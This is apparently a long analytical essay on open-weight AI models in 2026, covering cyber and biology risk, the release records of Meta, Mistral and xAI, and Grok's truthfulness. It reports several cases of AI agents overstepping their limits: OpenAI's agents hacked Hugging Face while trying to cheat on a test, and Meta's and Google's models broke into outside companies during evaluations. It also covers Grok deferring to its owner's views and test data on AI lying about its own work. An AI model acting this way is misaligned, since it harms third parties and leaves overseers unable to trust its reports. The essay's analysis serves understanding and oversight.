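Suppose a hospital has 200 computer systems and secures each one with probability 0.99. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 200 are secure is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a probability of 0.999 for each system, it would be about 82%. The hospital needs to be nearly perfect everywhere because an attacker can choose the weakest system.

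An attacker who gets into one system has usually not reached anything valuable yet. In one of AISI's simulations, the attacker has to complete 32 steps to get through a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got stuck after about 11 steps on average. If the company had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, the intruder would complete all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time. Nobody was watching for intruders in AISI's simulated networks, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be.

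The same arithmetic can therefore favour either side. An organisation that watches its network gets many chances to stop an attack, but a small organisation may have nobody to watch it at night. Open models could help by reading security alerts around the clock at a low price, though attackers pay the same prices. AISI estimated that a long run of GLM-5.2 in its simulations cost $46, compared with about $85 for closed models of similar ability, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19.

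### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder got in through the company's system for processing datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it already used a language model to sort its security alerts.

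The company then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

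At that point, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had broken in while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

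The case shows that open weights can help defenders in ways that closed services sometimes do not. Zuckerberg later wrote that Hugging Face had used open models to patch holes, but Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack, not with patching them.

Closed-model companies could solve part of the problem by checking who their customers are and relaxing safeguards for genuine security teams. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. This is good advice for companies that have AI engineers and powerful computers, as Hugging Face does, but a small hospital has neither.

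Delangue argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

Developers may have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. The network equipment company Cisco has published open models called Antares that specialise in finding flaws in code. Criminals could use these too, but a model that can find flaws and cannot carry out a whole attack should favour defenders more than a general agent like GLM-5.3 would.

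It may also be too late to keep these abilities from criminals. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026) took them to believe that nobody could now limit powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users, and agreed. If he is right, holding back one more open model would change little, though holding back a much better one could still delay criminals for some time.

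### Meta's model and the company it hacked

On 5 August 2026, five days before it resumed open releases, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed some of the other company's internal systems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said that Irregular, the firm it used to test the model, had inadvertently given the model internet access through a "misconfiguration", and that the model had then exploited a security flaw. Meta promised a full account once it had investigated.

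Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed Anthropic's similar incidents to configuration errors too, whereas OpenAI's agent had reached the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw. Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Willison noted that Gemini had guessed passwords until it got into one company, and had found login details for the other two in a public code repository.

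None of these incidents involved a criminal or a downloaded copy of the model. They count against the idea that a closed model is safe just because its owner controls it. The Gemini cases also support part of the argument that open weights help defenders, because a cheap open model could probably have warned the companies about a weak password or publicly exposed login details.

Yet releasing such a model also lets many more people make the mistake that led to Meta's incident. Suppose, for illustration, that one test in a thousand accidentally gives an agent access to the internet. A laboratory that runs 100 tests has about a 10% chance of at least one accident. If 100,000 people download the model and each runs one test, about 100 of them will have an accident. Meta and Irregular could correct their configuration once they knew about the mistake, but nobody could correct it for all those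 people. The victims might never learn whose agent had attacked them.

### Evidence that would settle the cyber question

The most useful evidence would be a record of serious break-ins at ordinary organisations, such as schools, clinics and small businesses, before and after the release of a model like GLM-5.3. If break-ins fell, and fell most among organisations that used open models for defence, that would strongly support Meta's and Mistral's claim. If break-ins rose, especially among organisations slow to install security updates, attackers would probably have gained more.

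To separate the effect of open weights from that of AI in general, researchers would also need to know whether attackers could have got the same help from a closed model, and whether defenders could have used one instead. That is difficult because attackers do not disclose which model they use, and even Hugging Face could not identify the model used to attack it. Insurers may be able to help, since they see claims from thousands of organisations and often pay for the investigations.

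Epoch AI has estimated the cost of turning a published patch into an attack. In a simpler test that could be done sooner, other researchers could measure how quickly attackers can do this with an open model and compare that with how quickly organisations install the patch. If open models help organisations install patches in hours instead of weeks, defenders could have the advantage even over attackers with the same model.

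### Biology

In biology, knowing about a weakness does much less to remove it, because vaccines and treatments take a long time to reach people. Open models can help university laboratories study diseases cheaply and privately, but they are unlikely to help immunize a whole population as quickly as a virus can spread.

The marginal risk has probably grown since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In December 2025, AISI reported that AI models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It estimated that open models generally trailed closed ones by four to eight months, so open models with comparable abilities were likely to appear during 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested for comparison.

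OpenAI had already begun in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as reaching the "High" level for biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the same level if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then require new methods, including ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

These findings do not show that a beginner could make a biological weapon with an open model. Someone who gets the right answers from it may still lack the materials, equipment or practical skill. But a small added risk matters more with biological weapons than with most kinds of hacking. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 10,000, and such a pandemic would kill 20 million people. The release would then add an expected 2,000 deaths a year, and nobody could detect the change in risk by counting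 pandemics.

Researchers would therefore have to test people's abilities directly. They could randomly assign beginners to three groups and give them harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. One group would have only the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards, and the third an open model without refusals. If the third group did no better than the others, that open model's marginal risk would probably be small. If it did much better, Meta and Mistral would have to show that open models also help people develop and distribute treatments fast enough to prevent mass deaths. Until they could, it would be safer to release a model only after strictly filtering its training data, and to run the same trial on the filtered version with a search tool attached.

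## What the companies released and what they held back

A company that thinks open weights make the world safer should release them even when that costs it money. Meta and Mistral have published the weights of many models since 2023, but both have kept some of their best models closed. Their licences also often restrict the companies most able to compete with them. xAI has released old versions of Grok, one of them about a year after its launch.

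### Meta

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only | Noncommercial research |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public | Free for business use, but companies with over 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use its output to improve a rival language model |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Public | Much the same |
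| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public | Same user limit, but developers could train other models on its output if they put "Llama" in the name |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public | Same user limit, and no licence for people or companies based in the European Union |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public | Apache 2.0, a standard free licence with few conditions |
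| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement, and Meta forbids military use |

Meta at first tried to control who had LLaMA. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights as a torrent on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. That July it let anyone download Llama 2. The license's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's competitors. Fortune (2023) reported Meta's argument that developers could "stress test" open models and help fix them, which was an early version of its safety case.

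Openness cost Meta little in those years. The company earned nearly all its money from advertising and needed language models for its own products anyway. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies with closed models (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This explains why Meta could afford to be open, but it also makes the Llama releases weak evidence of what Meta would do if openness became expensive.

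In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg cited "novel safety concerns" as the reason to be careful about what Meta released openly. Meta's business had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and in June Meta had agreed to pay about $14 billion for a large stake in Scale AI, whose founder, Wang, joined Meta to run its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta did not release the weights of the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark.

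When Meta resumed open releases in August 2026, it promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) described as its most advanced model on the market at the time. Axios reported that the weights would come within weeks. Meta released them nine weeks later in a version with extra safety training, presented in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

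By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It launched the even more capable Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta kept its promise about a particular model, but anyone who had expected its best model got an older one.

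Wang then made this a policy. He said Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) also described the new model as part of an effort to earn subscription income outside advertising. Zuckerberg's 2024 remark applies much less well to a company that sells subscriptions, because customers may not pay Meta for a model they can get from a cheaper host.

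Constantin contrasted this with Zuckerberg's criticism, five weeks earlier, of rivals that hold back their best models. Meta can answer that it has not kept Muse Wonder for itself, since people can use it through Meta's app, but OpenAI and Anthropic can say the same of the closed models they sell. A balance of power that depends on access to Meta's service also lasts only as long as Meta provides it.

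### Mistral

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Public, by torrent | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Public, first by torrent | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed | Paid access |
| 24 July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Public | Free for research and noncommercial use only |
| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
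| 6 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4, preview | Closed | Paid access |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Public | Free, except for companies that sell access to models |

Mistral has no advertising business to pay for its models. Five months after it released Mistral 7B, it launched the closed Mistral Large and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would offer the model on its cloud and invest €15 million. Mensch said commercial income would pay for expensive research. The closed release was consistent with the founders' 2023 plan to negotiate access to their strongest models. But customers who used Mistral Large through Microsoft's cloud could not examine its weights, the same restriction the founders had criticized in OpenAI's models.

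Mistral went much further towards openness with Mistral Large 3, releasing it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which let any company host the model and compete with Mistral for customers. But by December 2025 developers could already download strong Chinese models for free, so Mistral would have found it hard to charge for a closed model of similar quality.

Mistral released its next model, Large 4, on tighter terms. Its announcement on 6 October 2026 used the word "open-weight" six times, but the technical documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon" (Le Recul, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the date for the weights. Mistral published them on 29 October, after using the three weeks since the preview for more training, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter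 Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most people and businesses can use, alter and share Large 4 freely, even inside products they sell. A company of any size that sells access to models as a service needs a separate licence for any commercial use. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, found it unclear which products count as a model service. The licence includes any product that gives customers "meaningful control over the inputs", but it does not define "meaningful". A company selling a chatbot that answers any question might need to ask Mistral first.

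Cornelißen also reported that Mistral noticed after the preview that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months but released the weights before doing so, so copies already downloaded will not have the improvements.

Mistral nevertheless makes a bolder promise than Meta. Its post on the release said it was committed to building the world's most capable models and "releasing them openly". Mistral has not yet had to choose between keeping that promise and earning income from a world-leading model. At the end of October, Large 4 scored 26 points on a combined test by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best open models scored 32 and the best closed one scored 59.

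### xAI

| Model | Launch | Release of weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024, about four months later | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5, a version of Grok 2 | August 2024, for Grok 2 | 23 August 2025, about a year later | xAI's own licence, which forbids using the model to train other general-purpose models |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Musk promised it for about February 2026, a year later | |

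Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, partly because it no longer shared its technology. Less than three weeks later, xAI published Grok-1, so OpenAI could no longer point out that his own model was closed. xAI released the raw model, from before it was trained to be a chatbot, so people could not use it to reproduce the Grok they talked to on X.

In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would open each model once the next one was fully out. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 six months after it launched Grok 3, and by then it had also launched Grok 4. Under Musk's rule, Grok 3's weights were arguably due as well, but he said their release would take about six more months.

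Since open models usually catch up within a year, a year-old Grok adds little to what people can already download, and xAI probably loses few customers by releasing it. The delays make Musk's complaint about OpenAI's secrecy less convincing, because he also kept his newest models closed while he had customers for them. They do not count against xAI's safety claim, which is about the goals an AI should have.

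In July 2026 Musk promised to make all the code of the social network X open source. *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the promise followed criticism of how Grok handled users' code. Outsiders could use X's code to check how X chooses the posts they see, but they would still need Grok's weights to run Grok without xAI.

### Belief and business interest

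| Change | Reason the company gave | Its commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta opened Llama 2 in July 2023 | Outsiders would find and fix faults | It lived on advertising and trailed OpenAI |
| Meta became more cautious in July 2025 | Superintelligence raised new safety concerns | Llama 4 had disappointed, and Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory |
| Meta resumed open releases in August 2026 | A few companies should not control AI, and American open models should beat Chinese ones | Its models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic |
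| Meta kept Muse Wonder closed in October 2026 | Safety and capabilities | It wanted income from subscriptions |
| Mistral closed Mistral Large in February 2024 | Sales would pay for research | It needed revenue and had a new partner in Microsoft |
| Mistral restricted the hosting of Large 4 in October 2026 | Customers should own and control their AI, which explains the release but not the restriction | It sells hosting itself |
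| xAI opened Grok-1 in March 2024 | OpenAI had betrayed its name | Musk had just sued OpenAI, and Grok trailed GPT-4 |

The simplest explanation is that the companies opened models when it helped their business and closed them when it did not. Meta's safety argument changed direction twice in fifteen months, while AI kept becoming more capable. If danger alone had made Meta cautious in 2025, it should have been more cautious in August 2026, but it promised to open the most advanced model it had on the market. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short, and that it also wanted to reassure investors. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's August essay and none of "advertising".

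The EU's AI Act may have given Meta another reason to divide its models this way. The Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Constantin noted that Meta's split between weaker open models and stronger closed ones matches this rule. The exemption seems more useful for Muse Glimmer, which has a standard free licence, than for Muse Spark Open, whose restrictions may disqualify it.

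More charitably, Meta may think a model is safe to release if people can already download one that is as good. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports Meta's own figures for a programming test, on which the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Judging releases by their marginal risk would be a sensible safety policy, and would explain why Meta can open Muse Spark and keep Muse Wonder closed.

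However, the policy does little for Zuckerberg's balance of power. People can already download Kimi K3, which is slightly better at programming than Muse Spark Open, so Meta's release doesn't make them much stronger against a company that has Muse Wonder. Muse Spark Open did beat every rival Meta listed on a test of using software tools, and an American model may suit buyers who don't trust a Chinese one. But if a release adds very little danger because equivalent models already exist, it will usually add very little power for the same reason.

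Business interest and sincere belief can also coincide. Someone who thinks AI should be open is more likely to start a company like Mistral, and then to find customers who want open models. Belief and interest can coincide in the same way at closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to the models they say it is safer to control. A company's commercial motive therefore does not show whether open weights are safer.

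A company would give much better evidence that it believes its claims by releasing a model it could otherwise sell at a high price. Llama 3.1 was Meta's best model when it came out, but Meta was not selling access. Mistral Large 4 comes closer because it is the flagship of a company that makes its money by selling AI, and a large business can now run it without paying Mistral. But Mistral kept the right to charge other hosts.

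### Whether open weights spread power

Meta and Mistral both claim that publishing weights prevents a few companies from controlling AI. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (*Nature*, November 2024), disputes this. It accepts that outsiders can examine, reuse and extend an open model, though how much they can do depends on what its developer shares. But it argues that openness alone does not break up the concentration of power in AI, because large companies still control most of what people need to build and distribute AI, such as chips, data, paid labour and programming tools.

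They also argued that openness can help a large company keep its position. One of their examples was PyTorch, the free software that most researchers use to build models. Meta created PyTorch, and it can easily adopt outsiders' improvements because they build with the same tools. Muse Spark Open continues this pattern. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published on the day of the release, presented PyTorch tools for training the model further. These tools help developers, and Meta benefits from the improvements they publish.

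A month before the *Nature* paper, the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open source software, published a strict definition of open source AI. It requires developers to share enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and to let anyone use the system for any purpose. The makers of the leading open models have not followed it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the required information about training data.

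The newest licences also fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Riley reported that Meta forbids people to use Muse Spark Open for military purposes or critical infrastructure, and makes them put a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label on their products. The ban may well be wise, but the definition would still rule it out. The ban also limits who gains power from the model. For example, an electricity company in a small country could not use Muse Spark Open to protect its grid.

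Mozilla describes a much more open project, in which a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. The project shows that full openness does not require a large technology company. But the consortium needed public supercomputers, which supports the point in *Nature* about who controls computing.

Developers have moved to open models in large numbers, which is the best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google in the number of requests. So open weights have helped some newer companies take business from large ones. But these figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or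 Gemini directly, and a shift of power from California to a few Chinese laboratories does not give power to ordinary people.

Developers also find open models easier to try than to turn into finished products. In Mozilla's survey with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the share of projects that reached that stage was 12 percentage points lower for open models. Developers cited computing costs as an obstacle more often than anything else.

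### What it takes to run an open model

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how precisely the computer stores each one. Eight bits make a byte, so a model with *N* billion weights at *b* bits each takes up about *Nb*/8 gigabytes. Developers can round the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
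|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The computer also needs some memory for the text it is working on, but a good laptop with 32 GB has enough to run Muse Glimmer at 4 bits, and Meta designed the model for laptops. No ordinary home computer can hold Mistral Large 4. Cornelißen reported that the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, which have 288 GB each.

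Meta ran Muse Spark Open on desktop computers by connecting two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, which together can hold the model's 816 billion weights at 8 bits per weight. The model is divided into many parts and uses only 42 billion weights for each token, but all of them have to be in memory in case the next token needs them. The computers therefore read about 42 GB per token. Each Mac Studio can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if the two take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. A model that used all 816 billion weights for every token would produce at most about 1.5.

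That is fast enough for one person to use, and a small firm could keep its private documents on its own machines. But most households can't afford two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, and people with cheaper machines have to use weaker models. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's test in September, while the best one for a single server was 10 points behind.

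Even an organisation that can afford the chips may not want to run the model itself. Suppose a hospital rents eight B300s at $5 an hour each, or $40 an hour in total. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy about 19 million tokens. Paying Mistral is cheaper unless the hospital needs more than 5,000 tokens per second around the clock, though it might still run its own copy to protect patients' records.

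Most people who use the largest open models will rely on a company that hosts them, and their main protection is the ability to switch to another host. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price. Customers can respond to such an increase by moving to a cheaper host if any company may host the model. Under the licence for Large 4, every competing host needs Mistral's permission, so Mistral can limit how far others undercut it. Meta's terms are looser because hosts need a separate agreement only if they have passed $20 million in revenue over twelve months, but those hosts are also the most likely to have enough chips to serve many customers.

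People who have downloaded Muse Spark Open can keep it for as long as they like, but Meta will decide whether to release anything better. Training the next model takes far more computing than running the last one. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train Large 4. If each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is less than 8 megawatts. Meta's AI infrastructure is passing five gigawatts, according to the interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). That is more than 600 times as much power. In the same interview, Zuckerberg and Wang discussed committing over $100 billion before they knew whether their models would work.

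## Whether Grok has been truthful

Grok, which Musk promotes as a truth-seeking model, is the best available test of xAI's safety claim. Although Grok is far from a superintelligence, its record can show whether xAI knows how to make a model truthful, and who decides what counts as true.

### How a company trains for truth

A company can't directly program a model to be truthful, but it can influence what the model says through the text it learns from, the way graders score its answers in training, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The owner's views can affect all three.

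According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company trained that model on public data, data it generated itself and data it obtained the rights to. Earlier Grok models also wrote sample work for it to imitate, and automated checks screened out samples that looked problematic. Whoever designs those checks decides what counts as a problem. In June 2025 Musk said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. If Grok had learned something false, it might delete accurate sources as errors, and the next Grok would be trained without the evidence against the mistake.

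After a model has learned from text, people or other models score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge how severe an undesirable behaviour is and reducing the reward to match. In a simplified version, an answer that earns *r* points for doing the task well, and that the judge gives a severity of *s*, receives

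*r* − *λs*,

where *λ* is how heavily the company punishes the behaviour. Suppose a model gives both a careful and a blunt answer to a question about immigration, and each earns 1 point. If the judge considers the careful answer evasive and gives it a severity of 0.5, then with *λ* = 1 it receives only half a point. Training will make the blunt answer more common, whether or not it is more accurate. A company can run a program to see whether it works, but no such test can settle whether an answer is evasive.

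The system prompt is the quickest part of Grok to change, because an employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The new instructions apply to everyone's conversations. According to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company uses the prompt to steer Grok towards honesty and "maximal truth-seeking". An employee could also use it to steer Grok towards something else.

Grok may therefore give a false answer because the model is inaccurate or dishonest, or because it is following instructions in its prompt that xAI's managers never approved.

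### Five incidents in 2025

In February 2025, a few days after xAI launched Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. The instruction could have made Grok's answers misleading even if every sentence was accurate, because they would have left out the evidence against Musk and Trump. Grok revealed the instruction when users asked, so the dishonesty came from the prompt rather than the model.

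On 14 May, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up there, has promoted the claim that white South Africans face genocide. A South African court had called that claim "clearly imagined" in February. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the prompt without authorisation early that morning, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. If xAI's account is right, this was mainly a failure to control changes to the prompt, and the second in three months.

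In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users. On 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software that passes instructions to the version of Grok on X, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The update included instructions that Grok was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct and should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A model that reflects the tone of an extremist post will probably write something extremist, whether or not it is true. xAI had given Grok instructions that conflicted with truth-seeking and failed to foresee their effects, and this time it did not blame a rogue employee.

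xAI had launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, without the safety report that AI companies usually publish with a major model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. He found nothing in the prompt that told it to do so. xAI explained that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had therefore looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company.

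This case is the most revealing because apparently nobody told Grok to search for Musk's opinion on a war in the Middle East. The searches were not hidden, since users could see them listed, but Musk's opinion is poor evidence about the war. xAI responded by changing the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect political bias in models, reproduces Grok 4's prompt, which includes the instruction "Trust your own knowledge and values". But a model gets its values from training, which xAI controls, so Grok could still repeat Musk's views without searching for them, and users would find that much harder to notice.

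In November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said people had used "adversarial prompting" to manipulate it into saying absurdly positive things about him. A truth-seeking model should be able to answer sensibly even when a question invites a silly comparison, as some of these did. The answers were inaccurate. To check whether they were also dishonest, a tester could ask Grok separately how fit each man was, without suggesting a comparison, and see whether its answers still favoured Musk.

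### Published prompts and disagreements with Musk

xAI kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts, and this is good evidence that it wants outsiders to be able to check its work. Anyone can read the instructions and object to them. However, readers cannot confirm that the published text is complete or that Grok is using it. They also cannot see the grading rules, which probably affect Grok's answers more. Users, not xAI, first drew attention to the problem in all five incidents.

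Grok has also contradicted its owner, Elon Musk, many times. It has listed him among the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. In June 2025 it wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. These answers suggest that xAI did not want Grok only to repeat Musk's views.

Musk's reactions count against him, though. He called the answer about political violence "objectively false", complained that Grok was parroting the established media and said he was working on it. The next month, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this idiotic and promised a fix, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, a favourite concern of his, according to The New York Times. xAI had replaced one opinion with another rather than corrected a factual error, since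 no experiment can establish which of these threats is the biggest.

The newspaper also asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. Between May and July, more than half of the answers moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy, and about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

### Hallucination and honesty tests

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. xAI has published several comparisons, and Grok does well in most of them.

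| What xAI measured | Grok | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of unsupported or invented claims, August 2026 (lower is better) | Grok 4.6: 1.7%; Grok 4.5: 0.98% | GPT-5.5: 1.1%; Claude Opus 4.8: 3.4% |
| Correct answers to questions that need several web searches, August 2026 | Grok 4.6: 81.6%; Grok 4.5: 85.3% | GPT-5.5: 87.8%; Claude Opus 4.8: 84.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 75.0% |
| Fully true reports by a coding agent about its own work, July 2026 | Grok 4.5: 84% | Claude Opus 4.8: 59%; GLM-5.2: 38% |

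The test of coding agents is especially relevant to safety because people who supervise agents often have to rely on the agents' own reports. xAI compared each agent's report of what it had done, such as fixing a file or running a command, with the state of the files afterwards. Grok 4.5's reports were true much more often than those of the two competitors.

Grok 4.6, xAI's newest model, did worse than Grok 4.5 on both accuracy tests that xAI repeated in August, even though it was better at most coding and office work. xAI compared Grok's rate of invented claims only with those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, though it included newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its coding comparisons.

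An apparent error by xAI is another reason for outsiders to check these figures. In July, xAI reported scores of 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5 on the web-search test, and the same two scores on an unrelated database test. A month later it put both models at around 85% on the web-search test, so somebody had probably copied the wrong numbers in July.

One outside result favours Grok. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model declines to guess when it does not know a fact. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) reported that Grok 4.20 avoided a wrong guess 78% of the time in March, the highest score on the test when the model came out.

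Hallucination tests measure accuracy. To measure honesty, xAI uses a benchmark called MASK, which *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes as a test of whether models knowingly contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It has more than 1,000 public examples. In each, the tester gives the model a reason to lie, such as by asking it to write a press statement for a company that has lost its customers' data. The tester then asks the model neutrally, in a separate conversation, whether the company lost the data, and compares the two answers. If the model consistently says the data is gone when asked neutrally but denies it in the press statement, it has lied. A model that has the facts wrong will give the same wrong answer both times, which MASK does not count as a lie.

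| Model | xAI's report | Dishonest answers | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Obvious role-play does not count |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Obvious role-play does not count |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Earlier rules |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Earlier rules |
| Grok 4 | As restated in April 2026 | 43% | Earlier rules |

Grok became more honest between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, which xAI thought might be because it followed instructions better. The fall from 27% to under 1% is much harder to interpret, because xAI changed the grading at the same time. The new rule is sensible, since saying something false while playing a role is not lying. But without a score for Grok 4.20 under the new rule, nobody can tell how much of the fall reflects greater honesty. The reports also do not show whether Grok is more honest than other models, because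 they give no MASK results for competitors.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports the result for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. xAI defended the release by saying it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. But programmers also need honest models, since an agent that lies about whether its code works can do a lot of damage.

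Grok's confidence in its answers has come closer to matching their accuracy. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence in each, about nine should be right. xAI tested this on very difficult expert questions by grouping the answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The typical gap was 58 percentage points for Grok 4 and 19 for Grok 4.20.

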